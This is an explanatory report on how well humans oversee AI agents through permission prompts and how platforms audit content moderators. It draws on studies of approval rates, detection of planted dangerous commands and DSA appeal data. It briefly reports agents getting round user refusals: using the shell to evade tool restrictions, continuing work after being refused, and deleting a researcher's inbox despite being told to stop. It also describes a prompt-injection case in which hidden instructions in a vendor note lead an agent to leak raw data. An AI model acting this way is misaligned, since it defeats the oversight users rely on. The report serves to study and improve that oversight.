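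A company can use planted flaws to time the first two stages accurately because it knows exactly when each flaw appeared. Timing the repair would take a drill or a real incident, since a harmless test leaves nothing to repair. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat longer review times after a surge of flags as a warning that the reviewers cannot keep up. But reviewers can shorten these times by dismissing flags without reading them, so a company that reports faster reviews should also report the detection rate on planted flaws for the same period.

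## Permission prompts in AI agents: what the tests and logs found

Permission prompts are convenient for measuring oversight because software records every click and researchers can show a reviewer a dangerous request without running it. In four tests published in 2026, people rejected between 14% and 76% of bad requests, depending on the test. The 14% figure comes from the largest controlled study, which also most closely matched how developers work.

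### What the reviewer sees

A coding agent combines a language model with a program, called a harness, that carries out the model's requests. When the model produces a request, such as a command to run, the harness checks it against a set of rules, then runs it, blocks it or pauses for the user's approval. The harness passes the result back to the model, which produces the next request. A session can involve hundreds of these cycles, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

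A comparison of six products found different default permission rules. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot require approval before changing a file in the user's project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor do not. This makes their approval rates hard to compare, because a product that requires approval for every edit will record many easy approvals.

Products also differ in how they let users respond to a permission prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes one product that lets the user edit a request before approving it and another that accepts comments on a whole plan. A user who corrects a request before approving it has clearly reviewed it, but a log that records only "approved" or "rejected" would not show the correction.

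Users often have to judge the raw command. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a line of shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user could choose to approve it and never be asked again about that editing command. Short commands can be just as opaque. Approving "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, permits whatever code the script contains.

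Sometimes the prompt doesn't contain the evidence a user would need to reject the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A vendor's note with hidden instructions leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted and the file name is unremarkable, so a user could read every word of the prompt and still approve it.

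### How prompts disappear

Users can remove prompts by writing a rule that allows certain commands, by clicking "don't ask again", or by turning prompts off. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Some rules allowed any command, and far more allowed an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

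Experienced users turn off permission prompts more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved everything in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

Since August 2026, Anthropic has also been changing Claude Code's default to auto mode, in which a second AI model checks each action in the user's place and blocks those it judges dangerous. According to the company's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start in this mode unless the user picks another. Future records of manual approval will therefore come mostly from people who chose to keep the prompts, and they may be more careful than earlier users.

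### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, the company reported 97%. If it calculated both figures the same way, the rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%.

The rise in the approval rate is a little surprising. Allow rules remove the commands that a user already trusts, so the remaining requests should be riskier and approved less often. People who don't want to review anything can turn prompts off, which should also lower the rate among the remaining users. Something must have outweighed these effects. The agent may have made fewer bad requests, users may have paid less attention, or newcomers may have behaved differently. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

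Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users click by reflex. They may, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence of it. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions from Anthropic's other customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If dangerous requests are about that rare in Claude Code, users who reject 3% of prompts could in principle be catching all of them.

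The company's comparison of plans with single actions is more informative. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan gives users more to disagree with, since a safe plan can still take the wrong approach, and people who ask for plans may also be unusually attentive. The gap shows that users judge the direction of the work, but it doesn't measure whether they would notice a dangerous command.

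Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures confirm that harmful actions get through manual approval, but they aren't detection rates, because they leave out sessions that raised no flag and because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task.

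### One dangerous command per session

To measure detection directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 people, described in a results chart as "paid developers", through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. Participants knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the participant approved it. Approving it had no harmful effect.

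The testers rejected the command in 143 of the 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%, which suggests that people would add little as a second check under these conditions.

The study had enough testers that chance is not a serious problem for its main result. The 95% interval for their detection rate is about 11.6% to 15.8%. The more important doubts are about what the study measured and whom the testers represent.

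Anthropic published the results in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default, so a low score for people supported a decision it had already made. The post does not include the commands, so outsiders can't easily judge how obvious the danger was. However, Anthropic had openly acknowledged auto mode's limits in its March post. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees had authorised, and the company conceded that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

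The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no files of their own to lose. A developer working on her own project might check the prompts more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

A bigger gap is the missing false-alarm rate, so we cannot tell whether the testers were reviewing at all. If they rejected 3% of harmless prompts, as Claude Code users do with prompts in general, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, which is poor but above zero. If they rejected 13.6% of harmless prompts, it would be zero. Auto mode has a rough false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the share of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff that the March version blocked. Nearly all of the 10,000 were presumably harmless.

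Testers detected the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but differences between testers could also explain the gap, because each session contained only one dangerous command and the post doesn't say whether the vendor randomized its position. If the command appeared at a fixed time, for example, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would have been the fastest clickers, and they might have approved it at any point.

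Even with random positions, the testers might only have become more reluctant to reject prompts. If they rejected 3% of harmless prompts early on and 0.5% later, their d′ would be about 0.93 at both points. Anthropic could show whether this happened by publishing how often testers rejected ordinary prompts at each stage.

### Eighteen actions in plain words

In the same month, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people outside the software industry. Each of 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including sorting the inbox, travelling to the airport and tidying up after the trip. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participant had read about. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Every action came with an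 everyday-language description.

Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, a model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10, including all 7 bad ones, to 44 people. In the third, 35 people first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rule could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask.

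The people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the bad ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Pooled across all participants and actions, their false-alarm rate was 5.9% and their d′ was about 1.8. They spent an average of 142 seconds in total on the decisions, or about eight seconds each.

These 34 people blocked some bad actions far more often than others. Thirty approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 7 approved a public post saying that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call, they blocked about 68% of the bad actions. Yan counted an action as bad if the task did not authorise it, but many people would probably welcome the airport call, so some of these "misses" may be decisions that the participants would defend.

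Setting rules in advance gave less protection. Participants in the third design blocked only about 40% of the bad actions, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved what the assistant asked for. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 bad actions that went ahead. In 56 cases, the assistant asked about a bad action that the participant had earlier said it should never take. Participants approved 24 of these, so what people say beforehand is a poor guide to what they will do at the prompt.

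The three groups reported similar levels of control, effort and understanding, although the first group blocked about 50% more bad actions than the third. Asking overseers whether they felt in control would not have revealed this difference.

The study used a simulation without real money or messages. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, but excluding those people gave similar results.

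### Why one group caught 14% and another 60%

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them bad, and showed each person one of four displays. The simplest was an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action. The fullest quoted the user's original instruction and showed where the file had come from and the combined effect of the steps so far.

| Test | Bad requests | What the reviewer saw | Bad requests rejected | Good requests rejected | d′ |
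|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | A command | 13.6% | Not reported | Unknown |
| Hossain and colleagues, simplest display | 6 of 12 | A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | 6 of 12 | Instruction, history and combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 |
| Yan, deciding on every action | 7 of 18 | A plain description | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |

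Reviewers with the fullest display were better at telling good requests from bad, though they also rejected more of both. They took a median of 33 seconds per decision, about twice as long as those with the simplest prompt. Most of the gain came from adding facts. Reviewers who saw the same facts in a plain log rejected 67.5% of the bad requests, and the further improvement from arranging the facts better could be due to chance.

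Technical language could explain some of the gap between Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants, since a shell command is harder to read than "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass". But a browser game suggests that people who know shell commands can recognise dangerous ones. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two thirds of them. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, some did so by denying nearly everything. Only 20.8% caught every threat while denying at most a fifth of the safe commands.

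The players knew that threats were coming, and many probably had a technical background, since the game spread through a forum for programmers. If Anthropic's testers had the same ability, and the commands in Anthropic's test were as obvious as the game's most destructive ones, the testers could have caught about 88% by looking properly. Dividing 13.6% by 88% suggests that they looked properly at about 15% of the prompts. This rough estimate suggests that inattention was a bigger problem than ignorance.

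The rarity of bad requests is a likely reason for the inattention. People miss more targets when targets are uncommon. Bad requests made up 39% of prompts in Yan's first group, while Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session. Within Yan's study, though, a higher share did not help. In the second group, 70% of prompts were bad, and participants still blocked only 53.9% of those actions. Perhaps the share matters only when bad requests are rare, or perhaps participants assumed that the model had already dealt with the worst ones.

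Yan's participants also only had to supervise, whereas Anthropic's testers answered prompts in the middle of programming work. Competing tasks are a well-established cause of complacency. A lack of personal stakes cannot explain much of the gap, because none of these tests put the participants' own files or money at risk.

No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are uncertain. Anthropic's test comes closest to a developer's ordinary day, when dangerous requests are rare and she has other work to finish. The other tests are better evidence of what people can do when they expect dangerous requests and concentrate on finding them.

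### When the prompt was missing or uninformative

Reports of real damage show how permission prompts fail outside experiments. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused files or could be made to do so. They classified the reports with the help of an AI agent and reviewed its labels. Among cases of harm or demonstrated attack with a known outcome, 40% involved a loss that the user could not fully repair.

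Failures of user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make the action's effect clear (a few reports involved both). The most common failure was therefore that no review took place. A test that plants dangerous prompts would never reach these users, so an organisation that tests its developers this way should also count how many sessions run with prompts off.

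The reports can't be used to estimate how often prompts work, because users who reject a dangerous command rarely write about it. They also come mostly from people who noticed the damage, so the proportions among these public failures may not hold for failures in general.

Rejecting a request doesn't always prevent the action. In 77 reports, an agent could get around a restriction on its built-in tools by using the shell, for instance by printing a file that it had no permission to open. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes an interview with a developer who said that after he refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but carried on working. He could not tell whether it was complying with his refusals. A test that counts every rejection as a catch may overstate how much harm the reviewer prevents.

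### What developers say about their own reviewing

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." They then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

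Survey responses suggest that users' attention depends on the type of request. About 77% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same about unexpected requests. If that is accurate, users could approve most requests and still carefully review the few that matter. But self-reports are unreliable. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, while considerably fewer said they read the requests carefully.

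In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, including running destructive commands and reading secrets, and found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, which was not significantly lower than the 67% among the rest. A manager therefore cannot assume that a developer who carefully reviews her agent's code also reviews its permission prompts closely.

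Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven kinds of action. The survey cannot show why, and some people may be more honest about their habits. Still, employers have reason to doubt that telling developers about past incidents will change how they respond to permission prompts.

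### Whether interruptions are a better sign

A developer who turns prompts off can still watch her agent and stop it. Anthropic's February study found that people with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the agent's next stop, while more experienced users interrupted in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and intervening, which doesn't necessarily mean they are giving up oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favourable, with a headline that they "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since the rate nearly doubled but more than nine turns in ten still ran without an interruption.

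Interrupting an agent is, in one respect, better evidence of engagement than approving its requests, because users are less likely to do it out of habit. They have to approve requests to get on with their work, but they have no such reason to stop an agent while it is working. When they do stop it, they have usually noticed something.

Developers often interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky command. A developer who notices when an agent is wasting time may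 still overlook a leaked password.

The interruption rate can also rise without any increase in vigilance. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users have less reason to interrupt because the default settings make them approve each step. Measuring interruptions per turn may also mislead if experienced users have longer turns. For example, if a new user interrupts 5% of turns that contain 10 actions each, and an experienced user interrupts 9% of turns that contain 20, the new user interrupts once every 200 actions and the experienced user once every 222. The experienced user would look more vigilant per turn but slightly less vigilant per action.

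Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less to correct, so a falling intervention rate doesn't prove neglect.

A single interruption is better evidence of attention than a single approval, but neither the interruption rate nor the approval rate accounts for how often the user should have acted. The interruption rate is also easy to inflate, because a developer can stop her agent now and then and tell it to continue.

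A better measure would compare interruptions with what the agent was doing at the time. A company could stage sessions in which an agent visibly begins something harmful on a disposable copy of a project, and similar sessions in which it does nothing wrong. The detection rate would be the share of harmful sessions that developers stop, and the false-alarm rate would be the share of harmless ones they stop. The company could also record how quickly they react. None of the studies above included such a test.

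Speed matters because an interruption comes after the agent has started. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, and a single command can delete a folder in far less time. Yan recounts the case of an AI safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and kept going after she told it to stop.

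## Content moderation: checking a sample of decisions again

Social media companies can check their moderators, the people who decide which posts break a platform's rules, without planting any errors. A second person judges a random sample of the posts a moderator has already judged, without seeing the moderator's decisions, and the company counts how often the two agree. This method, called repeat review, is the industry's main measure of quality.

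### What AI removes and what people see

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish data on their moderation twice a year (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU, 94.1% of them by software without human review (Hutchinson, *TikTok continues to add users in EU*, 2026). It had 3,738 moderators, 41% fewer than in October 2024.

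Meta is also shifting content review to AI. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that AI already did half of the company's content review in June. The 90% in that headline seems to refer to work rather than staff. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) describes a plan to give AI more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year. In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

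Human moderators mostly review the cases that software can't settle. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical arrangement in which the system immediately removes posts that it flags with high confidence, and trained reviewers judge the rest, along with users' reports and appeals. Some tools display the AI's tentative judgment for the reviewer to verify.

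Platforms still need these reviewers to moderate hate speech, for example. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested automatic detection on tweets in several languages. Of the 0.5% of tweets that the software scored as most hateful, 38% on average were merely offensive, with swearing or aggression but no attack on a protected group. Full automation would therefore either remove a lot of harmless content or miss much of the hate. In a simulation where people checked what the software flagged, about 1,000 moderators could prevent most exposure to hate in German, but it would take at least ten times as many for Arabic.

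Moderators decide quickly. In a study by Calabrese and colleagues, 25 professional Snapchat moderators took about 18 seconds per text post, or 200 posts an hour without a pause. The fastest averaged under 7 seconds and the slowest 45. In 2019 The Verge described a Facebook contractor in Phoenix whose moderators handled up to 400 posts a day, at under 30 seconds each. TikTok's removal figures work out to about 13 human-reviewed removals per moderator per working day, but this isn't a comparable measure of workload because it excludes posts that moderators reviewed and left up.

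### How repeat review works

A careful version has five steps.

1. The company draws a random sample of each moderator's decisions, including posts she left up. A sample of removals alone would not reveal the violations she missed.
2. It hides her name, her decision and any label the AI suggested, and mixes the posts into a second moderator's ordinary queue.
3. The second moderator sees the same material, applies the rules that were in force at the time, and chooses an action and a reason.
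4. If the two disagree, a more experienced third person settles the case, also without seeing the earlier decisions.
5. The company calculates how often the first moderator was right, separately for posts she removed and posts she left up, and shows her the cases she got wrong.

Checking decisions again can show whether moderators are judging for themselves only if the second moderator can't see the AI's labels. Suppose an AI labels 1,000 posts as hate speech and is wrong about 100 of them. Two moderators who accept every label will agree on all 1,000, so they will look perfectly reliable even though they both made the same 100 mistakes. If the second moderator never sees the labels, her disagreements will expose many of these mistakes. The company can then calculate the first moderator's detection and false-alarm rates.

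A company can also have a moderator decide some of her own old cases again. Calabrese and colleagues cite research in which non-professional moderators often changed their minds about whether a post was toxic without learning anything new. If a moderator agrees with her own earlier decisions only 90% of the time, her employer can hardly expect her to agree with a colleague 95% of the time.

### Why 95% agreement can mean nothing

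When violations are rare, two people will agree on most posts even if neither reads them. Here, a moderator and an auditor have judged the same 1,000 posts.

| | Auditor removes | Auditor keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator removes | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| Moderator keeps | 25 | 949 | 974 |
| Total | 26 | 974 | 1,000 |

The moderator and the auditor agree on 950 posts, or 95%. But of the 26 posts that the auditor would remove, the moderator removed only one, about as many as if she had picked 26 posts at random.

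Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement the two would reach if each removed the same number of posts as before but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table, *p*ₑ is 0.026² + 0.974², or 0.9494, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.9494) / (1 − 0.9494), or about 0.01.

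A moderator who kept all 1,000 posts would agree with the auditor 97.4% of the time, more often than the moderator in the table, but her kappa would be 0. If she instead removed 26 posts and the auditor agreed with 20 of those removals, raw agreement would rise only to 98.8%, while her kappa would rise to 0.76.

Raw accuracy can mislead in the same way when violations are common. In the Snapchat study, 90% of the posts broke the rules, so a moderator who always clicked "violation" would have scored 90%. Without AI help, the study's moderators scored between 73% and 92%. Most of them probably judged posts no worse than someone who always clicked "violation", even if they scored below 90%, because the answer key came from crowdworkers and the professionals may have known the rules better.

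Kappa falls when violations become rarer, even if the reviewers are just as good. Suppose two moderators each catch 90% of violations and wrongly remove 2% of harmless posts, with independent errors. Their kappa is 0.78 if half the posts are violations, but 0.27 if only 1% are. A platform therefore shouldn't compare the kappa of a team that handles flagged posts with that of a team that handles random ones. It is safer to have the third reviewer judge the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, and then report detection and false-alarm rates. Oversampling removed posts reduces the reviewing needed, provided the company weights the results to match the real mix of removed and kept posts.

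### What a suggested label does to the reviewer

The Snapchat study offers some reassurance about professionals. Each moderator judged 800 posts with no help, 800 with the rule that the post had supposedly broken, and 800 with the offending words highlighted and tagged. The researchers, several of whom worked for Snapchat's owner, included deliberate mistakes. In each set, 10% of posts broke no rule. Another 10% did break one, but in the two sets with explanations, the explanation for these posts was wrong. Neither kind of help significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on these posts. Highlighting saved 1.34 seconds per post, and showing the rule saved no time.

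One reason may be that moderators hardly looked at the general rule. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they consulted it only when in doubt, and 12% said they ignored it. But 60% said they used the highlighting consistently, and it did not measurably mislead them either. The moderators were experienced and were judging text under rules they knew well. The result may not hold for new recruits or for moderators at the end of a long shift.

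People without that experience follow wrong suggestions more readily. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered 122 questions that an AI was unsure about. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but didn't significantly improve it when the AI was wrong. Participants who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. These were not moderation tasks, but platforms also send moderators cases that the software couldn't settle confidently.

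Showing evidence seems to work better than showing a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several displays on people checking facts. Displays that included the AI's verdict helped the most when the verdict was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall. Showing only the evidence the AI had found, with its search results, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on cases the AI had judged correctly, without lowering it on the others.

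*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result among 450 people who were reporting illegal posts under German law. The AI gave some of them one suggested legal provision with a short reason, and gave others arguments for and against several provisions. When the AI was wrong, the second group chose the right provision more often. The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was correct, but it didn't improve the reasons people wrote and sometimes made them worse.

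Showing reviewers an AI's suggested labels can also bias the answers a company uses to grade that AI. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave crowdworkers suggested labels for subjective tasks of the kind common in moderation. They accepted so many that the overall distribution of labels changed, and the AI scored higher when graded against the resulting labels. Meta says, in a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré, that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people. That comparison would favour the AI if the reviewers who supplied the correct answers had seen its decisions first.

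Some reviewers resist an AI's suggestions better than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables that an AI had filled in. Those with a more negative view of AI changed more entries that were already correct, but they also caught more errors and were more accurate overall.

### Fatigue and disturbing material

Practice alone can make moderators faster. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people looked at 15 pairs of posts and chose which of each pair a moderator should review first. They spent 31.7 seconds on the first pair and 13.2 on the last, a drop the researchers attribute to familiarity with the task. We can't infer much about an eight-hour shift from 15 pairs.

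A moderator who gets faster during a shift may be practised or tired. Blind second reviews can help separate the two, because practice makes a moderator faster without reducing agreement with the second reviewers. The company would need to compare about 435 decisions from the start of shifts with 435 from the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 95% to 90%. It should also check that the posts reviewed late in shifts are no harder than those reviewed early.

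Disturbing material also strains moderators. Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed 213 moderators and found moderate to severe psychological distress in more than a quarter. Distress was higher among those who saw distressing content more often. The survey did not measure the quality of moderators' decisions, so it cannot show whether distressed moderators miss more violations or become quicker to remove anything unpleasant.

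Softening abusive material might protect moderators, but it could also hide what they need to judge. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a tool that conceals the target of a hateful comment and rewords the abuse, while letting the moderator open the original. In a simulated moderation task with 80 participants, the tool did not reduce accuracy, but it also did not reduce fatigue or improve mood. Participants rated the comments as less severe when they used it. A company that adopts such a tool should have its second reviewers judge the original wording, because otherwise both reviewers could underrate the severity of the same post.

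### Appeals and Article 20(6)

The DSA lets software alone make the first decision about a post, but not the decision on a complaint. Under Article 20, users can complain to the platform for free about removals and about posts it left up after a report. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not make the decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". It does not specify how closely the staff must look, which may leave room for nominal review.

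The number of complaints TikTok receives doesn't make real review impossible. It received about 15.4 million in the second half of 2025. At one minute each, reviewing them would take about 257,000 hours, or roughly 285 people working full time for six months, which is a small part of TikTok's moderation staff. These numbers don't show whether anyone reads the complaints.

### What reversal rates reveal about the first decision

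Platforms often reverse their moderation decisions after a complaint. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the companies' own reports, finds that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a published outcome in the second half of 2025. The European Commission put the share at 30% of 165 million complaints since the Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply.

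The third of disputed decisions that platforms reverse doesn't show how often they are wrong overall, because people complain mainly when they think they have a good case. TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions that users disputed. In the same half-year, it said that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", Social Media Today reports. Both figures could be true. For example, if TikTok removes 1,000 posts, 24 of them wrongly, and all 24 of those users complain along with 28 whose posts were rightly removed, it will reverse 24 of 52 disputed decisions, or 46.2%.

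The reliability of the 97.6% figure depends on how the decisions were confirmed. TikTok said in its *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* (2023) that it judged its automated moderation by the outcomes of users' appeals. That method counts a wrong removal as correct if the user never appeals. A blind second review of a random sample would not have this problem.

A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous. YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of complaints. Its first decisions may have been better, or the staff who handled complaints may have been reluctant to contradict them. It may also have received more complaints with no merit, since it issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in those six months. YouTube could test these explanations by giving its complaints staff a mixture of posts with and without complaints, and hiding the original decision and whether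 anyone had complained.

Users who lose a complaint can go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. About one user does so for every 3,000 complaints decided. These bodies found against the platforms in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided in the second half of 2025, but the platforms lost many of those disputes by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) gives details for one of these bodies.

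| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform sent no content, user won by default | 7,378 | 72% | – |
| Reviewed and overturned | 1,714 | 17% | 59% |
| Reviewed and upheld | 1,193 | 12% | 41% |

The platforms lost 88% of these disputes when the defaults are included, but 59% of those in which the centre's staff saw the content. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports a similar gap at User Rights, a German dispute body where two of them work. User Rights found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified overall, but 72.1% where it carried out a substantive legal review.

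Even the 59% combines different kinds of mistake, since the centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave a reported post up and 52% of decisions to remove one. Its next report, *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), gives an overall rate of 74% for October 2025 to September 2026. Moderation may have become worse, but the mix of disputes also changed. Fraud and scams were the largest category of dispute from April, and the earlier report put the centre's overturn rate for decisions to leave such posts up at 80%.

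None of these rates measures human reviewers alone, because software made most of the original removals. Platforms would need to publish separate rates for decisions that software made alone, decisions where a person followed the AI's label, and decisions where a person rejected it. If independent reviewers overturned decisions that followed the label as often as those software made alone, the human reviewers would not be adding much, though the platform would still have to allow for people getting harder cases.

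### Accuracy targets and guessing the auditor

An accuracy target can make agreeing with the auditor matter more than being right. According to The Verge's 2019 account, Facebook wanted 95% accuracy from its Phoenix contractor and had auditors check 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions each moderator made in a week. One worker objected that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious drug sale, the system would record a correct decision. Moderators could recover lost points by persuading the auditor to change the ruling, and some threatened auditors who had marked them down.

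The samples were too small to judge individuals fairly. With 50 audited decisions a week, a moderator whose true agreement rate is 95% will fall below the 95% target in about 46% of weeks by chance, and one whose true rate is 90% will still meet it in about 11% of weeks. If 2.6% of posts are violations, as in the table above, a sample of 50 will contain only one or two on average, so the score hardly measures whether the moderator catches them.

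A moderator whose job depends on agreeing with the auditor will sensibly try to predict the auditor's decision. She may think that a sarcastic post mocks racists and should stay up, but expect an auditor in a hurry to read it literally. Removing the post then gives her a better chance of meeting her target. If both of them can see the AI's label, the obvious guess is that the other will follow it. Agreement then rises as independent judgement declines, and the company may conclude that its moderators and its AI are both improving.

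Paying people for accuracy may not help either. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants who could earn a performance-based payment were no more accurate than the rest.

Blinding auditors removes some of these problems. Auditors who can't see the first decision or the label can't simply confirm it, and they are harder to lobby if they don't know whose work they are checking. But moderators can still benefit from knowing what auditors usually say.

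To reduce that incentive, a company can score moderators on cases that experts have already decided. Several specialists, including someone who helped write the rule, study a post without time pressure and agree on the right action and the reason for it. The company then mixes the post into moderators' queues, as it would a planted error. A moderator scores best on these posts by applying the rule as its writers meant it, even if most of her colleagues misread it.

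The specialists will tend to discard posts they can't agree on, so the settled cases will be easier than the posts in the real queue. Their answers also go out of date whenever the rules change. Repeat review remains useful for the posts they discard. If careful moderators who can't see each other's decisions keep disagreeing about the same kind of post, the rule is probably unclear, and the company should rewrite it before marking anyone down for misapplying it.

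## Asking reviewers for a judgement of their own

Repeat review takes a second person's time. An organisation can get some of the same evidence from the reviewer it already has by hiding the AI's answer until she has recorded her own. Ghanem argues that someone who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. Once she has seen the AI's answer, she can revise hers, and the record shows whether she did. The organisation can also ask her to write down her reasons or answer questions about the case, though she can now get an AI to do both.

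### Counting switches towards the AI

The procedure in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is typical. Participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and in 20 of them participants made their own decision before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 also relied on lay people or crowdworkers, so most of this research is not about professional reviewers.

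Many of these experiments report how often people agreed with the AI or changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither figure takes account of whether the AI was right. Two other rates do:

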